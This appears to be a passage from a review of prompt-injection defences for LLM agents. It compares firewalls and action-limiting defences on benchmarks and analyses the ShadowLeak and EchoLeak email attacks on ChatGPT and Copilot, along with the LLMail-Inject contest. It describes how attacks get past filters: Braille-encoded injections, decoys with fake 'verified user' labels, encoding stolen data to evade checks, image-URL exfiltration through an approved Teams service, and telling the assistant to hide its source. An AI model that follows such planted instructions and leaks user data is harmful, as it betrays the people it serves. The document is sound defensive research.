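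Nasr and colleagues did not attack one type of defence because most of their attacks would have been certain to fail against it. In these "plan-then-execute" systems, the agent decides which tools to call before it reads any untrusted text, so a hostile calendar entry cannot add an email to the plan. But such an agent can do fewer tasks, because tasks often require reading a message before deciding what to do next.

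## A firewall between the agent and its tools

The detectors in the previous section either flag a piece of text or let it through. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested a firewall that rewrites the text instead. The team came from the research arm of the software company ServiceNow and several Canadian institutes. Their firewall reduced attack success on AgentDojo to about 0% and lowered utility much less than a detector did. This is some of the best experimental evidence for LLM firewalls, but the team also showed how to get past the firewall and argued that the tests it passed were too easy.

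### One tool call, step by step

The firewall has two parts. The Minimizer checks what the agent sends to a tool, and the Sanitizer checks what the tool returns. Both are ordinary language models with short prompts, so a developer can add them to an existing agent without training anything. In the main tests, the agent and the firewall both used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

In the inbox example, a tool call would go through these steps:

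1. The user asks for a summary of the inbox, and the agent prepares a call to its mail tool.
2. The Minimizer receives the user's request, a description of the mail tool and the details of the call. It removes any private information that the tool doesn't need. Here there is nothing to remove.
3. The mail tool runs and returns the messages, including the supplier's.
4. The Sanitizer receives the user's request and the messages. Its prompt tells it to remove any injection that wants the agent to do something unrelated to the request. It writes the messages out again, ideally without the line about the contract.
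5. The agent reads the new version and writes the summary.

If the Sanitizer misses the hostile line, the agent may try to forward the contract. The Minimizer checks that tool call too and may strip out the contract. But it can edit a call, not refuse it, so it is more useful against data theft than against other kinds of harm. Against one of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the Minimizer reduced attack success from 60.6% to 14.9% in the Slack workspace, but only from 37.7% to 22.5% in the bank. Many of the bank attacks send money to the attacker, and a payment tool needs an account number, so the Minimizer may leave the attacker's number in the call.

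### Rewriting instead of flagging

The Sanitizer rewrites the whole tool output rather than scoring it against a threshold as a detector does. It can also take into account the user's request, which the four detectors never receive. A line asking for a copy of a contract is normal in business mail but has nothing to do with summarising an inbox. The Sanitizer is therefore more likely than a detector to remove the supplier's polite request.

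Rewriting also causes errors that flagging cannot, because a detector can remove text but not invent it. In one test, a user wanted the best-rated hotels in Paris and London within a budget, and the agent asked its price tool about four hotels. The Minimizer replaced them with four famous hotels the agent had not mentioned, including the Ritz Paris and the Savoy.

A rewriting filter can help the attacker. Bhagwatkar and colleagues wrote one of AgentDojo's standard attacks in Braille characters and hid it in hotel reviews. The Sanitizer detected the Braille and reported removing it, but had translated it into plain English. The agent read the translation and booked the hotel the attacker wanted. Most of the other encodings they tried did not work.

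*PARSE* (2026) describes another rewriting filter, with a different weakness. PARSE's rewrite must keep every fact it extracted from the original document, so that the agent doesn't lose anything it needs. An attacker might therefore get an instruction through by presenting it as a fact. PARSE also only paraphrases documents that appear to contain few instructions, which made up about 59% of the paper's benchmark, and the paper found no evidence that paraphrasing reduces attack success. The paper doesn't test PARSE against attackers who know how it works, leaving that to future work.

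### Results on AgentDojo

Bhagwatkar and colleagues used AgentDojo's standard attack text in 949 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The detector in the table is Protect AI's. The tool filter gives the agent only the tools its task seems to need.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Utility, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 83.0% |
| Spotlighting | 41.7% | 71.7% |
| Sandwiching | 27.8% | 85.5% |
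| Detector | 8.0% | 41.5% |
| Tool filter | 6.8% | 73.1% |
| MELON | 1.0% | 68.0% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 53.6% |
| Minimizer | 18.2% | 70.0% |
| Sanitizer | 0.0% | 74.1% |
| Minimizer and Sanitizer | 0.0% | 58.4% |

The Sanitizer stopped more attacks than the detector and reduced utility far less. CaMeL, which restricts how an agent can use untrusted data, also stopped every attack but completed fewer tasks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not reproduce the results for CaMeL or MELON, so they copied the published figures. The 20-point gap in utility between CaMeL and the Sanitizer therefore comes from a rough comparison.

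The main table in the paper's later version puts the Sanitizer's utility at 74.1%, but the appendix still has the earlier figure of 67.7%. The loss is therefore either 9 or 15 points. In the appendix, the largest loss is in the Slack workspace, where utility fell from 92.1% to 60.3%.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues identified nine tasks in which utility dropped in at least two of three runs. In two of those tasks, the Sanitizer had removed something the agent needed. In the other seven, the Sanitizer had left the needed information in place, and they attribute the failures to the agent's variability. This explanation seems incomplete, because random variation should help the agent about as often as it hurts.

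They also report that the Sanitizer had no false positives on AgentDojo, which is hard to reconcile with their examples. In one, the Sanitizer flagged as unsafe a genuine bill that the user had asked the agent to pay. In another, it deleted the user's account number because the number did not match the landlord's. The prompt in these examples is broader than the one the paper lists for the Sanitizer, so the examples may come from a different version.

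In the last row of the table, adding a second firewall, the Minimizer, to the Sanitizer left attack success at 0.0% and reduced utility from 74.1% to 58.4%. The test could not have shown a benefit, because the Sanitizer had left almost no attacks for the Minimizer to stop. The Minimizer might catch some attacks that get past the Sanitizer in a harder test, since the two check different things, but the paper's harder test does not include the combination.

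The Sanitizer also slows the agent down, because it adds a call to a language model after every tool call. Without attacks, the AgentDojo tasks took 511 seconds with no defence and 1,697 seconds with the Sanitizer.

### Three more benchmarks and their flaws

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also tested the Sanitizer on three other benchmarks. In Agent Security Bench, agents plan a task in at least two stages, and in InjecAgent, they receive prepared tool outputs containing attacks. τ-bench, to which the team added attacks that try to steal data, tests agents in conversations with users.

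| Benchmark | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Sanitizer | Utility, no defence | Utility, Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench | 67.5% | 16.3% | 72.8% | 64.3% |
| InjecAgent | 8.3% | 0.3% | not measured | not measured |
| τ-bench | 56.1% | 0.0% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

These tests also revealed problems with the benchmarks. In some AgentDojo tasks, the attack text replaces information the agent needs. For example, a user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the injection has overwritten the charges and the account number, so the agent cannot complete the task even if it ignores the attack.

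Ma and colleagues used the same bill in their payment example, and their version also lacks the genuine charges and account number. The agent therefore had no real account to choose over the attacker's. This makes the example less convincing as an attack that diverts a genuine payment, although a criminal who sends a fake invoice controls the whole document.

AgentDojo's checks on utility can also be too strict. In one Slack task, the agent has to summarise an article and send the summary to Alice. The check requires Alice to have exactly one new message, so an agent that sends her the correct summary and also the attacker's link fails, even though it has completed the user's task as well as the attacker's.

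Correcting these problems raised the utility of an unprotected GPT-4o agent under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%. It also removed an apparent advantage of the Sanitizer. On the original AgentDojo, the agent completed 68.0% of tasks under this attack with the Sanitizer and 60.9% without it. On the corrected version, it completed 72.6% with the Sanitizer and 72.2% without it.

Agent Security Bench has a more serious flaw, because it counts an attack as successful if the agent calls the attacker's tool, but the benchmark itself adds that tool to the agent's plan. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let GPT-4o choose its own tools, attack success without a defence fell from 67.5% to 9.3%. They conclude that the benchmark caused most of the successes. This is true of GPT-4o, but on Llama 3.3 70B the rate fell only from 62.6% to 52.9%.

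InjecAgent does not measure utility, so its results cannot show how much a defence reduces it. Bhagwatkar and colleagues advise researchers to stop using results from InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, and to use their corrected version of AgentDojo instead.

The corrections did not make the attacks harder to recognise. On the corrected AgentDojo, the Sanitizer still reduced attack success from 34.3% to 0.0%. The attack text is easy to spot because it sits inside special tags and is labelled as an important message. More forceful wording can make an attack less successful. InjecAgent has a version of each attack that adds an order to ignore all previous instructions. Against GPT-4o, this version succeeded 3.8% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the plain version. Bhagwatkar and colleagues suspect that recent models have learned in training to ignore such obvious orders.

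### A three-stage attack

To test the Sanitizer more severely, Bhagwatkar and colleagues built a three-stage attack. Each stage after the first runs only on the cases where the earlier stages failed.

1. The first stage uses one of AgentDojo's fixed attacks.
2. The second tries seven templates that disguise the injection as routine or trusted information. Some add an obviously malicious passage as a decoy, in the hope that the firewall will remove the decoy and keep the rest.
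3. In the third, a language model rewrites the injection over ten rounds. It knows which defence it faces, and it receives the defence's feedback and examples of earlier successes and failures.

They ran the attack in AgentDojo's Slack workspace against the Sanitizer and PromptArmor, another defence that uses a language model to detect and remove injections. The table shows how much each stage added to the attack success rate.

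| Defence | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Total | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% | 57.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0.0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% | 57.5% |

The Sanitizer did much better than PromptArmor at the same utility. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute this to the Sanitizer writing new output and explaining what it removed, instead of looking for suspicious passages. The comparison doesn't prove that rewriting caused the improvement, because the two defences also use different prompts.

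The paper reports that attacks had notable success against the Sanitizer only in the third stage, but in its table the second stage accounts for 12.5 percentage points. This matters to operators because the second stage uses a template, which an attacker can copy without running a search or knowing anything about the firewall.

In one successful attack from the third stage, the attacker placed an obvious injection on a web page as a decoy, beside a request labelled as coming from the verified user. The Sanitizer removed the decoy but kept the request, which it described as legitimate user information. The agent then sent the attacker's link to Alice.

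The Sanitizer could not check the label, so it relied on the label's appearance. But the application had received the whole text from a web page, and a real request from the user would not have arrived that way. An ordinary program that tracked the source of each piece of text could have rejected the request without evaluating its wording.

### What "perfect security" meant

In the paper's abstract, Bhagwatkar and colleagues claim "perfect security" on all four benchmarks, which they define as an attack success rate of 0% or the lowest possible. This definition is loose enough to include Agent Security Bench, where 16.3% of attacks succeeded. They argue that most of these were scoring errors, because the benchmark counts harmless calls to the attacker's tool as successes. The rate on their corrected version was 2.6%, which partly supports this explanation.

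More importantly, the claim applies only to the attacks in those benchmarks, and according to the abstract, attackers can still bypass the firewall. A reader who saw only the first claim could easily believe that the Sanitizer had solved prompt injection. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) is more cautious and never treats a low attack success rate in a static test as evidence of robustness.

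The result is still useful because it shows that a short prompt to an existing model stopped almost every fixed attack, so a new defence needs to do more than that to be worth adding. The three-stage attack succeeded 30.0% of the time, well below the 90% or more that Nasr and colleagues' search achieved against three of the four detectors. But the two tests used different attacks, models and test cases, and the Sanitizer's own developers ran the three-stage test.

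### AutoDojo's wider comparison

*AutoDojo* gives a broader view of which designs withstand an attacker who adapts. Ma and colleagues ran its automated attacks against ten defences, including PIGuard.

Ma and colleagues tested DataFilter, which closely resembles the Sanitizer, but not the Sanitizer itself. DataFilter is a language model trained to read the user's request and a tool's output, and to return the output without any injected instructions.

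Four other defences limit the agent's actions:

- Progent derives rules from the user's request about which tool calls to allow.
- DRIFT plans the agent's steps in advance and checks any departure from the plan.
- CaMeL checks where the details of each tool call came from.
- ROPE blocks a call if a sensitive detail, such as an account number, came from untrusted text and not from the user.

The table gives the results with GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model.

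| Defence | Type | Attack success, static | Attack success, adaptive | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | Changes the prompt | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | Changes the prompt | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 | Filters text | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | Filters text | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| Protect AI | Filters text | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
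| DataFilter | Filters text | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | Limits actions | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | Limits actions | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| CaMeL | Limits actions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| ROPE | Limits actions | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |

DataFilter kept nearly all of the agent's utility, which supports the case for rewriting. But the adaptive attack succeeded a third of the time, more often than against PIGuard. On the newer DeepSeek-v4-Flash, DataFilter reduced adaptive attack success only from 16.5% to 14.7%. So giving a rewriting filter the user's request is not enough to make it robust. The Sanitizer might have done better or worse, since it uses a larger, general-purpose model and a different prompt.

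Developers could train a filter on the attacks that got past it. Ma and colleagues think this is worth doing, but point out that the attacker can run the same process against the improved filter. They doubt that any defence that judges a text's content can stay ahead of attackers, because the attacker can always adapt to the latest version.

An attacker may not need to know much about the filter. When Ma and colleagues gave their attacker PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure, the attacker's success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The attacker concentrated on getting past PIGuard and wrote texts that were less effective at hijacking the agent.

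A test of browser agents had a similar result with a newer model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) describes a detector that replaces any page it flags with a notice. It blocked 94.5% of the original attack pages. But when the attacker could make up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks, attacks succeeded on 93.6% of tasks without the detector and 84.2% with it. The detector raised the average number of attempts per task from about 10 to 17, counting tasks where the attack never succeeded as 64 attempts.

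### The defences that held and what they cost

All four defences that limit actions kept adaptive attack success below 8% on GPT-4o-mini. Careful wording helps an attacker less against them because they don't depend only on recognising an injection. If ROPE works as intended, it blocks a payment to an account number taken from an email even if the email looks genuine. DRIFT is a partial exception. It uses a language model to judge whether instructions conflict with the user's task, and the adaptive attack more than doubled the success rate against it.

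The comparison is not fully independent, because Ma is also the first author of *ROPE* (2026). The attacker also practised on versions of Progent and DRIFT that used a cheaper supporting model than the final test did, and Ma and colleagues say a better-prepared attacker could do at least as well. *AutoDojo*'s attacker is also fairly weak. In *ROPE*, its success rate against MELON was about 6% on the open model Qwen3-235B, while Nasr and colleagues' search reached 95% on Llama 3.3 70B when it was given details of how MELON worked.

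Utility is the larger problem. With CaMeL, the GPT-4o-mini agent completed 26.3% of its tasks, compared with 66.7% without a defence. Progent did well on AgentDojo, but it reduced utility from 46.7% to 6.7% on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. CaMeL needs policies written for each environment, and it completed no tasks in earlier tests on AgentDyn. ROPE did much better on AgentDyn, with utility of 43.3%, and adaptive attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time.

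AgentDyn is hard for these defences partly because many of its tasks require the agent to take a recipient from a tool's output. A user who asks an assistant to pay an invoice usually expects it to find the account number in the invoice. A strict rule against using untrusted details would block that payment as well as a payment to an attacker.

*SPILLWAY* (2026) rewrites tool output to sanitise it and separately checks which recipients or other targets the agent may affect, so a convincing text that survives the rewriting can still only make the agent act on a permitted target. No attack succeeded against it in any of 12 combinations of model and AgentDojo environment, while MELON and Progent each let at least one through in 11 of them. Those tests used AgentDojo's fixed attack text, which the Sanitizer had also stopped almost every time.

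## Attacks by email on ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot

In 2025, two security companies showed that they could steal data through widely used assistants by sending the user an email. One attacked ChatGPT and the other Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word and Teams. Neither attack used malware or required the victim to click on anything. Both emails were hard to tell apart from ordinary staff business, and the Copilot attack also got past three other safeguards.

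### The ChatGPT email

The web security company Radware attacked Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads sources for 5 to 30 minutes and then writes a report. Users can connect it to their Gmail account. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an email about a staff restructuring that listed ordinary tasks, such as finalising job descriptions. The email also instructed the reader's assistant to find an employee's name and address in the inbox and submit them to a compliance system, whose web address belonged to the attacker.

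In Radware's example, the user asks Deep Research to go through the day's emails and read every source that might cover the company's process for new employees. The agent reads the attacker's email and a genuine message from HR, then sends the employee's details from the HR message to the attacker's server.

In Radware's early attempts, the agent refused a plain request to send personal data to an outside address, and refused again when the email claimed that the user had asked for this. Later versions of the email claimed official authority and told the agent to keep trying and to encode the data so that a later check would not recognise a name and address. Radware could read parts of the agent's reasoning, which helped it work out why each version had failed. It adapted the attack by hand, much as the contestants did in Nasr and colleagues' study.

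OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the email worked 50% of the time in testing with that user request. Radware claims 100% for its final version. Neither company gives the number of runs. Radware had several working versions, so the two companies may have tested different text. Both figures apply to a single, very broad request on the same subject as the email. A narrower request would probably have lowered the success rate, as it did in Ma and colleagues' tests.

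Radware reported the problem on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and marked it as resolved on 3 September. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the case is not evidence of a campaign against real victims.

### OpenAI's argument about "AI firewalling"

OpenAI published part of the email in March 2026 to show how prompt injection had changed. Early attacks could be as simple as adding an instruction to a Wikipedia article, and models often followed it. Newer models are less likely to do this. OpenAI finds that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, in which a criminal manipulates a person with a false story.

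OpenAI uses the term "AI firewalling" to mean placing an intermediary between the agent and the outside world to sort inputs into injections and harmless text. It argues that such systems do not usually catch fully developed attacks, because detecting them becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often "without necessary context". For example, the same claim that the compliance system needs an employee's address may be true at one company and false at another.

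OpenAI gives no test results for this claim and names no products, so "not usually" is based on its own experience. Nasr and colleagues' results support the claim, since their search attack usually got past the four detectors they tested.

OpenAI's example is weaker support than the Copilot attack, whose email never mentioned an assistant. The email in OpenAI's example mentions the reader's "assistant tool" and asserts that the tool has full authorisation to retrieve employee profiles. Genuine staff emails seldom do this, so a detector could learn to treat it as a warning sign. Neither company reports running that email through an LLM firewall.

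OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, so the worker's employer limits the size of refunds rather than expecting staff to recognise every lie. OpenAI wants similar limits on agents, including Safe Url, a check for data that is about to go to a third party. But OpenAI still relies heavily on the model's judgement, and says that most of the attacks on ChatGPT that it knows of fail because the trained model refuses.

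OpenAI had already written in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams, was unlikely ever to be fully solved (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). It planned to keep finding new attacks with its own automated attacker and to respond to them quickly. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan that such testing can catch obvious failures but doesn't change the underlying problem. He wants much clearer limits on what agents may do and whose instructions they should follow.

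### One sentence from two senders

Suppose an employee in the personnel department receives this message: "Please send the new employee's details to our payroll adviser by noon, using the link below." The message is a normal request if the employee's manager sent it, but an attack if it came from a stranger who controls the link. If the employee's AI assistant obeys the stranger's message, the prompt injection has succeeded.

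A filter that receives only the text must treat identical messages the same way. Suppose 1,000 copies of a message arrive, 990 from managers and 10 from strangers. If the filter passes them all, it misses 10 attacks, and if it blocks them all, it stops 990 legitimate requests. A larger model or more training data would not help, because the text doesn't contain the information that separates the two groups. Real messages are rarely identical, but an attacker can closely copy the style of genuine ones.

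To do better, the filter would need facts from elsewhere.

| What the filter needs to know | Where it could find out | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent the message? | The mail system's checks on the sender | A criminal may have taken over the manager's account. |
| May this person ask for these details? | The company's access rules | Few companies have written rules for every kind of request. |
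| Who controls the link? | A list of approved suppliers | The list may not include a new adviser. |
| What did the user ask the assistant to do? | The user's own request | A broad request may cover almost any action. |

The employee's request to the assistant matters even if the manager really sent the message, because the manager was asking the employee, not the assistant. If the employee only wanted a summary, the assistant should mention the manager's request without sending the details. If the employee asked it to deal with routine requests, sending the details might be right, depending on the other three facts.

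AlignmentCheck and the Sanitizer already use the user's request as context. But a false label fooled the Sanitizer, so the context must come from a source the attacker cannot write to.

A company that can answer these questions reliably may not need a language model to make the decision. An ordinary program could refuse to send staff details to any address not on the supplier list, however the email is worded. For this kind of attack, giving a filter more context is likely to help more than improving its ability to interpret text.

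### Could a better filter succeed in principle?

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models, no fast filter can separate harmful prompts from innocent ones.

Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which locks a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a set amount of computation. In the best-known version, the solver starts with a number and squares it many times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number *n*. The final remainder is the key that unlocks the message. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so using more computers doesn't speed up the work.

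The person who made the puzzle can take a shortcut. Suppose *n* is 77, the starting number is 2 and the puzzle requires ten squarings. The remainders after dividing by 77 are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the key is 16. The maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so they can calculate (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2^10, or 1,024, and dividing 1,024 by 60 leaves a remainder of 4. The maker therefore only has to calculate 2^4, which is also 16. In a real puzzle, *n* is far too large for anyone else to factor.

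The attacker encrypts a harmful instruction with the key and hides the result in the wording of an innocent prompt. For example, a writer might be equally likely to begin with "Hello" or "Hi", so that choice can carry a 0 or a 1. Ordinary writers make such choices roughly at random, and encrypted text also looks random, so the prompt looks like any other. The model recovers the hidden text from the wording, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle.

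The result depends on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist. Cryptographers have good candidates but no proof.
- The filter runs much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues argue that a company with an equally powerful filter could use it in place of the model.
- The filter can test the model's responses during training, but cannot inspect its internal workings.
- Innocent prompts are highly varied, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through.
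- The model decodes the hidden instruction and acts on it.

The last assumption most limits how far the result applies in practice. Ball and colleagues build a model that behaves this way and acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. But they argue that theoretical flaws in cryptography have often looked artificial before criminals exploited them, and cite the theft of over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. Still, the theorem shows only that a fast filter cannot protect some possible models, not that this is true of the models companies use now. Ball and colleagues go further in the paper's abstract, where they conclude that external filters cannot make AI safe.

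The main theorem doesn't apply to slower filters, and some real filters are slow, such as the Sanitizer, which used the same model as the agent it protected. Ball and colleagues have further results for more powerful filters, but these results assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key. They also consider filters that rewrite prompts. A hidden instruction can survive the rewriting if the filter makes only the kinds of edits that would not remove a watermark (a hidden statistical mark in generated text).

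The paper is about jailbreaks, where the user wants the harmful answer. The proof should also apply to prompt injection, because it doesn't depend on who wrote the prompt. An attacker could hide a locked instruction in a supplier's email, and the attack would work if the assistant unlocked it.

The attacks on ChatGPT and Copilot used instructions in plain English, which a filter could read, so the theorem does not explain them. The filter lacked the facts needed to judge the instructions, which is a simpler and more immediate problem than a time-lock puzzle.

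Defenders against prompt injection also have an advantage that the theorem leaves out. Ball and colleagues note that a filter on a model's output is trivial to build when harmful output is easy to recognise. Harmful advice can be hard to recognise, but an attacker stealing data needs it sent somewhere, and a program can check the destination. The theorem also doesn't predict how many attacks a filter will miss in practice, so a filter that catches 95% of real attacks would not contradict it.

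### EchoLeak: an email that got past four safeguards

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailbox, files and Teams chats. Only employees can use it, but anyone can email an employee. Researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal any data in Copilot's context by sending such an email. They called the attack EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

The discoverers' own account is Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. The attack takes place in four steps:

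1. The attacker sends a long email that covers many common workplace topics, so that it matches many of the questions an employee might ask.
2. The employee asks Copilot about one of those topics, and Copilot retrieves the email along with genuine company material.
3. Following the email's instructions, the model picks out the most sensitive information it has and writes it into the web address of an image in its answer.
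4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, and the request carries the information to the attacker.

The discoverers call this "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to open the email or follow a link. The employee does have to use Copilot. (Aim's chief technology officer, Adir Gruss, told Fortune that Copilot scans emails in the background, but the technical account describes retrieval in response to a question.)

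Microsoft had several defences in place. Each one worked under an assumption that turned out to be false.

| Defence | Assumption | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier that looks for injections | An injection reads like an instruction to an AI. | The email addressed its human recipient and never mentioned an AI. |
| A filter that removes links to outside sites from answers | The filter recognises every way of writing a link or an image. | The attackers used a less common notation that the filter did not recognise. |
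| A rule that the browser may load images only from approved sites | Approved sites do not pass data to anyone else. | A Microsoft Teams service on the approved list would fetch any address it received. |
| References to the sources of an answer | The user can see which documents influenced the answer. | The email asked the recipient not to mention it, and Copilot left it out. |

The classifier failed in the way OpenAI describes. Ravia calls detecting such an email "inherently difficult (though not completely unattainable)" and adds that good collections of real injections for training a classifier are scarce. He identifies one warning sign, which is that an email from outside the company contained a request for information from elsewhere in the model's context. He argues that an outside email should have no access to internal data. Aim says it has built a product that detects this, but Ravia's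 account includes no error rates for it.

The next two failures were conventional software flaws. The link filter and the program that displayed the answer interpreted the same text differently, as the firewalls and web applications did in Akhavani and colleagues' study. The image rule blocked the attacker's site as intended, but one of Microsoft's approved services passed the request on.

These defences made the attack harder. Without a way around the image rule, the attackers would have needed the employee to click on a link. Their first way around it, through SharePoint, worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to an unfamiliar site, so they kept looking until they found the Teams service. Gruss says in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) that his team spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot.

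Several imperfect layers can make it unlikely that any one email gets through. But the flaws in the link filter and the image rule didn't vary from one email to the next, so once the researchers had found them, they could reuse them until Microsoft changed the software.

### Exploitation and repairs

Nobody has reported a real theft through EchoLeak. Microsoft told Fortune that the flaw had not affected any customers, and Ravia knew of none either. In the official record, reproduced by GCVE (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists exploitation as "none". Outsiders can do little to check this, because Copilot is a hosted service and the attack left almost nothing for a victim to notice.

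CISA also rated the attack as automatable. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft's score was higher because the company assumed that the damage could spread beyond Copilot and slightly affect the integrity of data.

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft tried to fix it in April, found further problems in May, and published its advisory on 11 June, after completing the repair. Gruss considered five months very slow, though he said Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them. Customers did not have to do anything, and heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* reports that Microsoft published the advisory only for transparency.

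Microsoft has said little about what it changed, beyond promising further layers of defence. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Copilot now strips embedded images and the less common kind of link from emails sent from outside the company, and that new options can restrict its use of outside messages. SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability* describes labels that customers can use to stop Copilot from processing external emails, and warns that such controls may make it less useful. With that restriction on, an employee could not use Copilot to summarise emails from suppliers.

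Copilot had similar flaws before and after EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an attack from February 2024 in which an email made Copilot search the inbox and hide the results in a link. The victim had to click the link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. In June 2026, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) announced another flaw that let an outsider obtain information from Copilot through command injection. The brief description does not mention email, so this flaw may have worked quite differently.

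### Would another firewall have helped?

The two attacks got past different kinds of protection. Radware mainly had to overcome the agent's tendency to refuse to send personal data to a suspicious address, and did so by rewriting the email. The Copilot researchers needed a convincing email too, but they also had to bypass a link filter and a browser rule, neither of which analyzed the email's meaning.

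A second network firewall at the victim's company probably wouldn't have stopped either attack. Deep Research sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so it never crossed the company's network. Copilot's answer made the employee's browser contact a Microsoft Teams service, which a company that uses Teams has to allow.

A second injection detector might have caught the ChatGPT email because of its unusual remarks about an assistant's authority. The Copilot email contained fewer signs of an attack, so a second detector would have been less likely to catch it, particularly if the detector had been trained on the same kinds of examples as Microsoft's classifier. Radware recommends stripping hidden text from emails before an agent reads them, but considers this far less effective than checking whether the agent's actions still match the user's request. Radware is developing a product to protect agents,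 so it has a commercial interest in this advice.

Reddy and Gujral conclude that only layered defences can contain attacks like EchoLeak. They base this on published accounts and ran no experiments. They list eight measures and judge which would block each step of the attack, but their judgements are not always consistent. For example, they write that EchoLeak would fail if Copilot never used outside emails to answer questions about internal projects, yet in their table they mark that measure as failing to stop the theft.

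Their table lists four measures that they expect would each stop the theft by itself, and none of them depends on recognising an injection. Three restrict where the browser or the application can send requests, and the fourth requires a person's approval.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) describes the attack as a longer version of one that researchers had already found in a dozen products. The attack needs a system that has access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. ChatGPT and Copilot both had all three. An email assistant is of little use without private data and cannot avoid hostile text unless it ignores mail from strangers, so its ability to send data out is usually the easiest of the three to restrict. Microsoft had restricted it but overlooked that an approved service could forward data to any address.

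## Several defences at once: the LLMail-Inject contest

In December 2024, Microsoft invited the public to attack a simulated email assistant in a contest called LLMail-Inject. The contest tested several defences, and some levels used all of them together. The 839 participants submitted 208,095 different attacks.

### The task and the defences

Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024) describes a task in which the contestant plays an attacker who sends an email to a user. The user then makes an ordinary request, such as asking the assistant to summarise the latest emails about a project, and the assistant searches a simulated mailbox for relevant messages. The contestant tries to make the assistant call a tool to send an email that the user never asked for.

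In some scenarios, the assistant saw the contestant's email only if its search returned it. The email then had to both hijack the assistant and resemble the mail the user was asking about. The attackers behind EchoLeak solved the same problem with a long email that covered many workplace topics.

The contest used four defences:

| Defence | How it works |
|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text of the emails so that the model can recognise it as data |
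| Prompt Shield | Uses a trained Microsoft classifier to detect injections |
| LLM judge | Asks another language model whether the text contains an attack |
| TaskTracker | Compares the model's internal activity before and after it reads the emails, looking for a change of task |

At the combined levels, one email had to get past all four defences. Their methods differ, but they all deal with an email's content or the model's reaction to it. None of them checks the recipient of the assistant's outgoing message.

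After each attempt, contestants learned whether the assistant had retrieved their email, whether a defence had detected it, and whether the assistant had sent the right message to the right address. They could therefore work on one obstacle at a time, changing the keywords if the search missed the email or the wording if a defence detected it. Outsiders attacking a real company rarely get this much information. Nasr and colleagues' search program got more, because it also received the detectors' confidence scores.

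A second contest, Re:LLMail-Inject, began on 13 March 2025. Microsoft's *Announcing the Winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) says the new contest reused two of the scenarios with improved defences, including a "high-precision blocklist" drawn from earlier submissions. High precision means that nearly everything the list flags is an attack. Such a list stops people from resubmitting old texts, but it does much less against new ones, and the contestants had already shown that they could write many.

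Success counts from a contest like this are a poor measure of how much a combination of defences improves on the best single defence in it. Contestants choose which levels to attack, write different emails for each, and carry what they learn from one level to the next. To measure the improvement, researchers need to test each defence alone and the combination against the same attacks or the same attacker.

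### How misses multiply

An attack passes detectors A and B with this probability:

P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

As a hypothetical example, suppose a company receives 1,000 attacks, and defences A and B each miss 10% of them. A lets 100 through. If B's misses are independent of A's, B stops 90 of those 100, and 10 attacks (1% of the total) get past both. But if B misses 80% of what A misses, it stops only 20 of them, and 80 attacks (8%) get past both. B's vendor can truthfully advertise a 90% detection rate in either case.

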